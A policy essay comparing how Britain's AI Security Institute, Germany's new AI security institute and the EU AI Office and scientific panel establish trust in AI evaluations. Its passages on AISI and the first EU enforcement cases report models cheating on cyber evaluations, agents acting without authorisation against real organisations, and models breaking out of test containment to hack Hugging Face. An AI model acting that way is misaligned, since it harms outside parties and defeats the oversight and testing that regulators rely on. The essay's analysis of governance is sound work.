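| Cooling Tower | Not completed | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts each time, a model with a fixed success rate of 45% could easily succeed three times one month and six the next, so chance may explain some of the rise on The Last Ones. But a single complete attack is enough to show that a model can carry one out.

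AISI's testers had told the model to attack and given it network access, and the simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it was inside them. AISI could not say whether the model could do the same to well-defended networks.

The published account leaves out the challenges, the transcripts of what the model did and the terms on which Anthropic gave access. The reasons for keeping American test questions secret also apply to the challenges and transcripts. But readers have to trust AISI that the "expert" challenges are expert-level, that 20 hours is a fair estimate and that the model succeeded without cheating. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Without the transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether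 cheating inflated April's scores. AISI has released its testing software, Inspect, and dozens of evaluations for anyone to use, but the published account of this evaluation doesn't include enough detail for others to repeat it.

The government tends to present this work as measurement. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, its press release for AISI's first public trends report, it promised "hard numbers" in place of speculation, which would fit the American column of Jasanoff's table. The simulated break-in is closer to the British column, because a minister can understand without statistics that a machine took over a simulated company network, but has to trust the people who watched it happen.

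At least one informed outsider, the software developer Simon Willison, believed them. His *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) called the evaluation an independent analysis that backed up Anthropic's claims. AISI has also corrected itself in public. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

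### What BSE did to this kind of trust

The BSE affair damaged this arrangement, in which experienced people look at the evidence and tell the public what they saw. Jasanoff writes that critics blamed lowered standards and lax supervision in farming and food production. The government created the Food Standards Agency and abolished its agriculture ministry.

It also followed British tradition by appointing a senior judge, Lord Phillips, to lead an inquiry into how officials had handled the disease up to March 1996. After trusted people had failed, Britain again relied on a trusted person, but this time the public could read the record, because the inquiry published its evidence and supporting papers along with its report in 2000.

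*GM Nation?*, a national consultation on genetically modified crops in 2003, was a bigger departure, because British regulators had previously tended to consult members of the public they had selected in advance. Jasanoff calls the consultation a substantial innovation and points out that the question mark in its name mattered. The wider debate was about both whether the crops were safe and how to govern such risks democratically. The consultation did not settle how the public should take part, and scholars went on to argue about the merits of "invited" participation, which officials organise, and "uninvited" participation, such as protest, which people start themselves.

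AISI's handling of its own mistakes suggests that it has learned some of the lesson about candour. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, described its security changes on 1 October, and later that month examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack. This was far more open than the official reassurances about beef. But AISI ran the investigation itself, whereas an outsider led the BSE inquiry.

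The directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November to warn that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control it. They were also frank about being "highly uncertain", and added that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. Burnham read passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees, and had the letter published the same day. His argument relied heavily on who was speaking, as ministers' arguments had when they used experts to calm the public about BSE, though Burnham used experts to raise an alarm.

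The lesson about consultation is harder to find. The plan in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) includes nothing like *GM Nation?*. Burnham did ask for "a new conversation about AI" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), but the participants he described were mostly governments, developers and experts. He also mentioned a clear example of consulting people selected in advance: the King had been convening work on the subject, with a session at the palace to follow discussions at Ditchley Park, a country house that hosts policy conferences.

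In June a member of the House of Lords called for public engagement and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, as saying that the government's approach is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has told a committee that Britain will benefit from AI only if people adopt it with trust, and that the government must "carry the entire country with us" (UK Parliament transcript). He treats public trust as necessary for adoption, whereas *GM Nation?* left open whether the country wanted the technology at all.

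Tests cannot determine how much risk is acceptable or what benefits would justify it. A public meeting could help people decide this, though it would be a poor way to check a model's score on a hacking test.

### From safety to security

The government defined AISI's work more clearly when it renamed the institute in February 2025. In a statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2025), it said the institute did not focus on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. The institute would concentrate on AI risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would work with the government's defence laboratory. The minister said the new name better described what the team had always done.

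That is partly right, because AISI had tested for cyber and chemical risks from early on. Since the change, it has also studied topics beyond espionage and weapons, including how chatbots inform voters, when models flatter their users and whether AI makes office workers more productive. Its staff also help run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The clearest changes are the explicit exclusion of bias and the closer ties with security agencies. For instance, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were among the bodies that jointly issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

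Complaints about a narrow remit predate the current name. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a Lords committee said in 2024 that government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, and warned of a "real and growing" risk that large companies would capture regulation. The government replied in 2025 that other teams dealt with bias, through a programme of fairness projects and its work on AI assurance, which involves checking AI systems.

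The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives reason to doubt that answer. It credits the government with reducing some risks, especially to national security, but finds that the law on other harms is patchy and that nobody coordinates the many regulators, so people harmed by AI may have no way to get redress. AISI could not fill this gap just by taking on more subjects, because it has no power to order a remedy.

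### What Parliament can ask for

Parliamentary committees do most of the public questioning of AISI. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes a hearing on 13 October 2026. MPs first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They put that evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI and senior officials together. Such hearings let the public see people who normally deal with each other in private.

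The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November. It praises AISI's expertise but lists ten gaps in the system around it, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, of legal powers to obtain models and of any power to halt a release. MPs pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety. A developer can hear AISI's conclusion and release the model anyway, so a trusted body's judgement may not settle the dispute.

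The first item on the MPs' list is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. However alarming it sounds, a 73% success rate on expert hacking challenges therefore has no set legal consequence. The MPs want the government to make such decisions and answer to Parliament for them, with researchers as advisers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on access to unreleased models. They suggest that AISI help set requirements for private British firms that check AI systems. The national accreditation service could then certify those firms. This would spread the work among more people, but it would need a wider mandate and could overstretch AISI's technical staff.

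The government has so far avoided committing to compulsory access. Narayan (2026) told the business committee in a September letter that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham went somewhat further on 30 November and proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories. But he asked companies to cooperate and did not announce a power to compel them. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

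## Germany: inclusive commissions and a new security institute

Germany has tried two very different ways of getting expert advice on AI. From 2018 to 2020, a parliamentary inquiry commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) brought together politicians, scientists, companies and a trade union, and wrote a report of about 800 pages. In June 2026, a council that meets in secret under the chancellor decided to create a security institute, which draws its first staff from two federal agencies. The commission fits Jasanoff's description of German public reasoning on nearly every point, much better than the institute does, though the institute's dependence on established agencies is fairly typical of Germany.

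### Nineteen politicians and nineteen experts

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, has used inquiry commissions since 1969 to prepare decisions on large and complicated subjects. It must set one up if a quarter of its members ask, so a governing majority can't refuse. Earlier commissions dealt with genetic engineering and, from 1987, the climate.

The AI commission began in 2018 with 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts, all with equal votes. The parliamentary seats went to the parties roughly by size: seven to the Christian Democrats, four to the Social Democrats and two to each of the four smaller groups. The experts included the computer scientists Hannah Bast and Katharina Zweig, Susanne Dehmel of the digital industry association Bitkom, and Lothar Schröder of the services union ver.di. No church had a seat, although one expert, Alexander Filipović, taught media ethics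 at a Jesuit college.

The commission divided its subject into six areas: the economy, the state, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. A project group of politicians and experts drafted the text on each area, and the full commission then negotiated a common version. Most of this happened in private, and journalists and campaigners complained. Their complaint is fair, but such secrecy is typical of German committees.

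The final report, published in autumn 2020, took "human-centred" AI as its guiding idea and recommended more research, better access to data and more training for workers. Members disagreed about how far the state should regulate. Those who rejected a passage could attach a special vote (*Sondervotum*), a signed dissent that appears in the same document as the majority's text, so readers can see who disagreed and about what.

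The report's recommendations were not binding, and their effect is hard to trace. The government updated its AI strategy in December 2020 and raised planned spending from €3 billion to €5 billion, but it had already promised the extra money in that summer's economic stimulus package. A few months later the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which moved the main debate about regulation to Brussels. The inquiry also finished two years before ChatGPT appeared, and it had organised its work by sector, which left no obvious place to consider the dangerous abilities of a single general-purpose model.

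### What it takes to retrace a finding

The commission's design makes sense if a sound finding is one that every relevant side has had the chance to test. A union official and an industry lobbyist who sign the same paragraph have presumably each checked it for anything that would hurt their members. Their agreement is evidence that the paragraph withstood scrutiny from both sides, which a scientist's signature alone does not provide. If they can't agree, the special votes show which step of the argument they found unconvincing.

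The special votes also help make the report *nachvollziehbar*, or retraceable, meaning that readers can follow its reasoning without replicating the work. Publication alone doesn't meet this standard, because a published number may come with no reasons.

Suppose an institute reports that a model completed 73% of expert hacking challenges, as Britain's AI Security Institute did in April 2026. An American critic might ask for the data, and a British minister might ask who ran the test. A German reader who expects retraceable reasoning would ask why these challenges represent real attacks, and why 73% should worry anyone when 50% perhaps would not. The institute could answer most of this without releasing the challenges, so this standard allows more secrecy about test material than the American one does, but the institute would still have to disclose its argument.

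Inclusive commissions also have weaknesses. Thirty-eight people can share a mistaken premise, and a text they can all sign may be vague where a decision is needed. Such commissions are also slow. Two years is reasonable for studying work and health care, but several generations of AI models can appear in that time.

### An institute founded by the National Security Council

The National Security Council made its decision on 8 June 2026. Chancellor Friedrich Merz leads the council, whose members are ministers and representatives of the security agencies, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). AI was on the agenda alongside Germany's emergency-preparedness laws, which the council also wanted to review. Table.Media's *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat wird wie Vorgänger-Gremium geheim tagen* reports the government spokesman's announcement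 that the council would meet in secret, as its predecessor did.

In Seoul in May 2024, Germany promised to support such institutes, and it founded one two years later. Wählisch writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026) that a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos against the German financial system brought the subject to wider attention. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the new body would follow the British model and bring together "top expertise", according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026).

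The institute, known as DE-AISI or AISI Deutschland, opened in Berlin on 31 August without a ceremony or photo call, as dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) noted. The digital and interior ministries founded it jointly, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). For now it is a "virtual" institute that uses the existing capacities of two agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates energy and telecommunications networks, covers safety.

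| | Inquiry commission on AI | AI Safety and Security Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Created by | Bundestag | National Security Council |
| Who does the work | 19 members of parliament and 19 experts | At first, two federal agencies |
| Main product | A public report to parliament | Model tests and advice to the federal government |
| Place for dissent | Special votes printed in the report | None announced |
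| Lifespan | About two years | Permanent |

The institute's tasks are to test capable models, analyse what they mean for security, advise the government and work with foreign institutes. Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026), an account of the launch on an IT company's website, reports that the digital ministry justified the institute partly by citing a growing risk that people will lose control of capable models. The ministry gave no figures for staff or budget. Bitkom had asked for at least €100 million over the first two years and €75 million a year after that, roughly the British level.

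Two months later, on 27 October, the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) summarised a government reply to parliament, which said that there were still no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, and that it would grow step by step.

### How much should it study?

The fullest legal analysis of the institute is *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* by Pralle, Frei and colleagues (Institute for Law and AI, 2026). They regard the institute's scope as the most important open question. The National Security Council seems to have had mainly cybersecurity in mind. The digital ministry has since announced a second phase with more subjects and more capacity, and wants the institute to assess the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks.

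Two camps have formed around this question. Bitkom wants the institute to research only the threats that the most capable models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) would also include privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in employment, health care and policing. They wrote a detailed plan for the institute with colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and the CISPA security centre. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, Kevin Baum, a co-author of the plan, describes the body they want as a "roof with interfaces" to industry, science, standards organisations and public authorities. Such a body would resemble the inquiry commission much more than a laboratory.

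Industry associations reply that other bodies already deal competently with labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics. They have a point, since an institute that studies everything may do none of it well. But a narrow mandate also makes it seem natural to leave some groups out. If it excludes working conditions and consumer protection, unions and consumer groups have no obvious claim to a seat.

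Pralle and colleagues would keep the institute's focus on national security without tying it to the EU's legal category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A specialised model trained on genomes might help someone design a pathogen and still fall outside that category. They also accept the risk that a loose definition of "frontier" AI would give the institute too much to cover.

### The case for a private-law company

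The same paper proposes making the institute a GmbH (limited liability company) owned solely by the federal government. It calls this a formal privatisation because the task would stay with the state and only the institute's legal form would change. The model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which has had its own statute since 2023.

The main reason is pay, because German budget rules generally forbid a federally funded body from paying its staff more than comparable federal employees earn. This makes it hard to hire people whom AI companies also want. The SPRIND statute lets SPRIND itself make exceptions for compelling reasons. It also lets SPRIND carry 30% of its annual federal funding into later years and move it between approved purposes. An institute whose research priorities may change within weeks could benefit from the same freedom.

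The government would appoint the company's director, could give the director instructions, and would have extensive rights to information. Pralle and colleagues consider this enough to preserve democratic accountability. It makes the institute answerable to ministers, but parliament and the public would get none of these powers directly, and a minister who can instruct the director could also tell the director to keep quiet.

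Registering a company would not be enough to secure these freedoms. They would depend on an enabling law, and the paper leaves open whether a public-law body could have them too. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) likewise asks for a statutory exemption from the pay rule. Supporters of a fast and flexible institute therefore need the Bundestag to pass a law, which it could use to require published methods or a supervisory board with outside members. The GmbH might therefore be the option that gives parliament a real say, even though it sounds like the least German one.

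### The problem of sharing a house with regulators

The government insists that the institute is not a regulator, although both of its founding agencies, the Bundesnetzagentur and BSI, are. The Bundesnetzagentur will coordinate Germany's enforcement of the EU's AI Act and supervise product sectors that had no regulator before (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Financial and media authorities keep their sectors, partly so that companies can keep dealing with officials they already know. BSI has its own enforcement powers in information security.

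A developer may therefore hesitate to show the institute an unreleased model, for fear that the network agency would use what it learned to ask the European Commission to act against the developer under the AI Act. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should share only general findings with the two agencies and withhold confidential details about particular developers. This is awkward while the agencies supply the institute's capacities.

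Wählisch worries about what happens if the institute finds a serious danger. Somebody has to be able to demand a correction, and it should be clear in advance when BSI, the network agency or the EU's AI Office must step in. If testers are kept too separate from regulators, Germany could end up with excellent research that has no effect. This concern conflicts with the need to keep developers' trust, and the government hasn't yet said how it will settle the conflict. One possible compromise is to pass details to regulators only when a finding crosses a threshold that developers know beforehand. Developers would trust the institute somewhat less, but they would know what they were agreeing to.

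### Who has a seat

The government has announced no board or council with seats for parliament, unions, churches, companies or civil society. It has promised a "structured transfer" of security-relevant findings to business and civil society, but this gives them no part in producing the institute's findings.

Business has nevertheless been prominent in the debate. Dehmel, who had a vote on the inquiry commission, welcomed the institute from outside in a press statement by Bitkom (2026), saying that Germany was catching up with Britain, the United States and France. Bitkom also wants one ministry clearly in charge, to speed up decisions and limit the kind of coordination that an inquiry commission exists to do.

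Other groups have also lobbied for an institute, as parliament's public lobbying register (the Lobbyregister) shows. KIRA, a think tank on AI risks, asked for an independent scientific institute set up as a federal limited company, or GmbH (Lobbyregister, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The German AI companies' association called for an institute to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks (Lobbyregister, *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut*, 2026). OpenAI, whose models the institute would presumably test, registered its support in August and offered to share its experience from abroad (Lobbyregister, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts*, 2026). Unions and churches have been far less visible in this debate.

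Germany's regions were more vocal than its unions. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and Saarland for Saarbrücken, where it offered to help with the rent. Individual members of parliament argued for Dresden and Darmstadt. Berlin won the first phase because it is close to the ministries, and the site for the second phase has not been decided. Germany has long spread its federal institutions around the country, so this part of the process did follow a familiar pattern of representation, with regions represented rather than interest groups.

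Members of parliament can question the government and debate its answers, as they can with any ministry. In a September debate, speakers from several parties wanted more safety and more technological independence (dpa-AFX, *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*, 2026). A month later, the Greens called for binding safety requirements and stronger state control of powerful AI systems (Bundestag, *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI*, 2026).

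### A departure from the German pattern?

The institute's founding departed from the German pattern. A small group within the executive made the decision in private, without a body representing the affected interests deliberating before parliament. The minister's promise of world-class experts emphasises technical excellence rather than the representation that pattern calls for. Even the council behind the institute seems not to follow German committee habits. Meyer and Neumann (2026), in *Der „Faktor Mensch“ im Nationalen Sicherheitsrat*, argue that its success will depend on the right people, good relationships and a healthy culture of argument. That view would fit well in the British column of Jasanoff's table, although they are writing about how well the council decides, not why the public should believe it.

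The institute's structure is more familiar. Two ministries share responsibility for it, and its authority currently comes from two established offices with legal duties, hardly at all from any named scientist. Its low visibility is also normal in Germany, but it is acceptable there when the public can inspect a body's mandate and membership before it begins working in private, which was not possible with the institute.

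Another, more innocent explanation is that the institute is a technical service. Security agencies everywhere work in secret, and union delegates are not expected to help run hacking tests. The German pattern of inclusive commissions would then apply only to the contested question of which risks the country should accept. This explanation works as long as the institute only takes measurements, but it is weaker if the second phase goes ahead, because weighing AI's opportunities against its risks is the sort of question Germany created inquiry commissions to address.

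The Bundestag could set up another such commission, and must do so if a quarter of its members demand it. Based on the 2025 election results, the Greens and the Left together hold 149 of the 630 seats, nine short of a quarter, so they would need votes from the governing parties or the far-right AfD.

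## European Union: a regulator advised by a legally constituted panel

Unlike the American, British and German testing bodies, the European Union has legal power over the companies that build the most capable AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents, test models and request access to them. The Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its global turnover (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

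These powers come from the AI Act, which also creates official advisers and regulates how they work. The EU has 24 official languages and few public figures whom people in all 27 countries know and trust. A European body therefore can't rely on a respected individual for credibility as a British one can, and much of its credibility has to come from detailed legal procedure.

### Four bodies with separate tasks

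The Act's strictest rules cover general-purpose AI models (those that can perform many different tasks) whose advanced capabilities pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Four bodies share the work of applying the rules.

| Body | Members | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office | Commission officials | Enforces the rules on general-purpose models |
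| Scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | Advises the Office and can formally warn it about a model |
| Advisory forum | Companies, civil society and academics, plus EU agencies and standards bodies | Gives technical advice from the people affected |
| AI Board | Representatives of the member states | Coordinates national authorities and advises the Commission |

Unlike a German inquiry commission, this arrangement keeps experts, interest groups and governments in separate bodies. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the members of both the panel and the forum on 1 June 2026, with permanent places in the forum for the EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies.

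The forum has two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial members. In November it elected Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which works on digital rights. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members then split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents, two subjects on which the Office may want advice. The forum can give its opinion on such subjects but, unlike the panel, cannot raise an alert.

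### Choosing sixty experts

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's rules. The European Commission chooses members from people who answer a public call, and they serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. They need scientific, technical or "sociotechnical" expertise, which can include knowledge of fundamental rights. They can't work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Their declarations of interest are public. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

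The panel should also have between one and three nationals of each member state, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable people apply. Together these countries must supply at least four-fifths of the members. The European Commission's published list includes experts from all 27 member states, and 49 of the 60 experts come from these countries, one more than the minimum. Germany has three members and Malta has one, although Germany has about 150 times as many people. The 11 experts from other countries include two Americans, two Britons and a Chinese researcher.

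The panel combines two of Jasanoff's national styles. Its experts qualify through their professional standing, as in the United States, but nearly every country also has one of its nationals on the panel. This resembles a German committee, except that the panel represents states instead of unions and industries.

The independence rule applies only during a member's term, and two panel members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. The EU still separates its experts from AI companies more strictly than Britain does, where former company staff run the tests themselves.

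The panel is less independent of the Commission. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and consults the chair when it assigns members to a task. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre supply the secretariat, and the secretariat must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members are paid for leading or contributing to a task only if the Office asked for the work, so investigations they start themselves are unpaid.

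The secretariat must publish members' names, CVs and declarations, the rules of procedure, and the panel's opinions and recommendations. It can withhold an opinion that would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". The regulation doesn't require the secretariat to publish minutes, vote counts or dissenting views, so outsiders may never learn how the experts disagreed.

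### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the panel to the AI Office about a particular model. The procedure has five steps.

1. **Gathering evidence.** Members can start work on an alert without waiting for a request. If they need a developer's confidential documents, a third of the panel must authorise the member leading the task, the rapporteur, to ask for them. The Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate.
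2. **Finding a ground.** *Article 90* of the Act allows an alert if the panel has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The panel can also raise one if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk.
3. **Voting.** A simple majority of all members must agree, which means 31 votes on a full panel.
4. **Sending the alert.** The panel uses a secure channel. It has to name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give its reasons.
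5. **Deciding what to do.** The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert, and can ask for more information before the clock starts. It then either closes the alert or, after informing the AI Board, uses its powers.

The Office's powers rise in severity, from demanding documents, to evaluating the model, to asking the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can hire panel members to do the evaluation. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

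Under the confidentiality rules, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see documents that the Office obtains for the panel, so up to 57 colleagues may have to vote on evidence they haven't read. They can ask questions and judge the argument, but they can't check it against the source documents. The panel's members would have to trust each other much as the British public trusts AISI.

An alert also does not oblige the Commission to act. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but the binding text says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The Office must give reasons if it refuses to request documents for the panel, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. The regulation also gives the panel no right of appeal.

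Companies have more ways to object. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk even though it meets the conditions, and can ask for a new assessment six months after a designation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's courts can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. They can also annul other binding decisions, but an alert isn't binding by itself, so there is little for a court to annul.

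EU judges usually defer to others on scientific questions. In 2002, an EU court rejected the drug company Pfizer's challenge to a ban on one of its antibiotics in animal feed. EU governments had imposed the ban even though the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The court held that the authorities may depart from expert advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. A court reviewing an AI decision would probably also examine whether the Commission had followed the procedure, considered the evidence and explained its decision. Judges would then have the final say in a dispute, as they often do in America, but they would mostly review how the Commission reached its view.

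### Writing the code of practice

The panel gives the EU a way to judge individual models, while the general-purpose AI code of practice was meant to work out what a careful developer should do. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, for example, but gives little detail on how. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company that signs can use it to show it complies with the law.

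Nearly 1,000 participants joined when drafting began in September 2024, including developers, smaller firms, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs ran four working groups. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline, and the Commission and the AI Board approved it as adequate.

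No experiment can establish how often a company should test a model for hacking ability, or how much outside checking is enough. The code's answers carry weight because people with opposing interests saw the drafts and could challenge them. This is close to the German way of establishing a claim. The important difference is that the chairs wrote the text and participants had no vote, so nobody could attach a signed dissent to the final version.

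Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in 2025 that the large developers had privileged access, including their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants had far less chance to speak. Copyright holders said the code failed to protect their work. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code went beyond the Act.

Access could have been unfair even though developers also disliked parts of the code. Separate meetings made practical sense because only the developers knew how their internal testing worked, and only they would have to follow the code. But the same reasoning would justify giving regulated companies extra access when almost any rule is being drafted. Publishing what the developers told the chairs would have addressed more of the complaint than the number of participants did.

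Four of the 13 people who led the drafting of the code now sit on the scientific panel: Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. They know the code better than almost anyone, which should help the Office enforce it. They may also have to advise on whether commitments they wrote are working. Europe has divided the work among several bodies but fills them from a fairly small group of specialists.

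### The food safety precedent

Scholars have long asked how the EU can make expert claims acceptable without a shared national public. In *Regulating Europe* (1996), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that European regulators could earn legitimacy through expertise, clear mandates, stated reasons and review by courts. *Taking European Knowledge Society Seriously* (2007), by an expert group led by Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne, was more critical. It found that European institutions tend to turn public concerns about a technology into questions about risk for scientists to answer, without consulting citizens who want to discuss what the technology is for or who will control it.

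The EU created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002, after BSE and other food scares had damaged trust in official advice. EU law applies the linear model by having EFSA's independent experts assess risks and leaving the Commission and national governments to decide what to do about them.

EFSA is also more open than the AI panel has to be. Anyone who registers can watch open sessions over two days, according to EFSA's *181st Plenary meeting of the GMO Panel*. EFSA's founding law also requires it to include minority opinions when it publishes its experts' conclusions.

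Openness didn't prevent a fight over glyphosate, a common weedkiller. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic, and a few months later EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. More than a million Europeans signed a petition for a ban and for changes to how the EU assesses pesticides. The Commission didn't propose a ban, but it responded to distrust of EFSA's finding by proposing to improve the assessment procedure. Under the resulting law, in force since 2021, EFSA publishes the studies that companies submit.

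EFSA's procedures gave all 28 member countries (now 27) a common scientific opinion on genetically modified crops, but many of their disagreements were about something other than safety. EFSA repeatedly found particular crops safe, but national governments couldn't reach the required majority for or against approval, which left the Commission to decide. In 2015 the EU let countries ban cultivation on other grounds, such as farming policy or land use.

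The AI Act departs from the EU's food safety model in one respect, by giving assessment and enforcement to the same body. The European Food Safety Authority is a separate agency that assesses risks but can't ban a food. The AI Office both assesses models and acts against developers, and it sits inside the Commission, whose leaders also want Europe to have a competitive AI industry. The scientific panel partly makes up for this by bringing in people with no stake in enforcement or in the industry's success, but they can only advise the Office.

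### The first enforcement cases

The system faced a difficult case before the Office had its powers. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a separate incident that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

In September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, responded by telling developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission hadn't publicly raised that option over specific incidents before. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*,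 which relays a Euronews report.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models and the prospect of AI improving itself. It then contributed questions for the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time and began planning work in areas including cyber risk, manipulation and biological weapons. The Commission's account of the panel's work mentions no qualified alert.

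It isn't clear that the Act covers the incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of whether the law applies to models that escape during testing. One can read the exemption as protecting research inside a laboratory, which would make it a poor defence once a model has attacked somebody else's computers. A company could reply that the exemption depends on why it was running the model, whatever happened next. The panel's sixty scientists can't settle this with evidence, because the disagreement is about what the law means.

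The Act's powers over general-purpose models arrived on time, but the EU delayed key rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. For example, some organisations that use such systems will not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Member states have also endorsed rules under which the AI Board's next chair will be elected for two years.

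### Too slow and too far away?

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from inside the political mainstream. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, said the Commission's working methods don't suit a technology that changes so fast and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The New York Times found that the Office's AI safety unit had only about 40 people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises both complaints.

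The record partly supports Voss. The Commission opened applications for the panel in June 2025 and took almost a year to appoint it. The special meeting took place more than two months after the Hugging Face attack. The Office must answer an alert within two weeks, but a demand for documents, an evaluation, a hearing and a court case, one after another, could take years, while developers release new models every few months.

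The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, replies that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, as The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports. She also argues that innovation depends on the trust that regulation creates. Her first point would be stronger if the dispute over testing were settled. But formal procedure gives the Commission a power that speed can't provide. The Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer, so its requests don't depend on the company's goodwill. When Washington asked companies to keep new models from Britain's institute, British ministers could only object.

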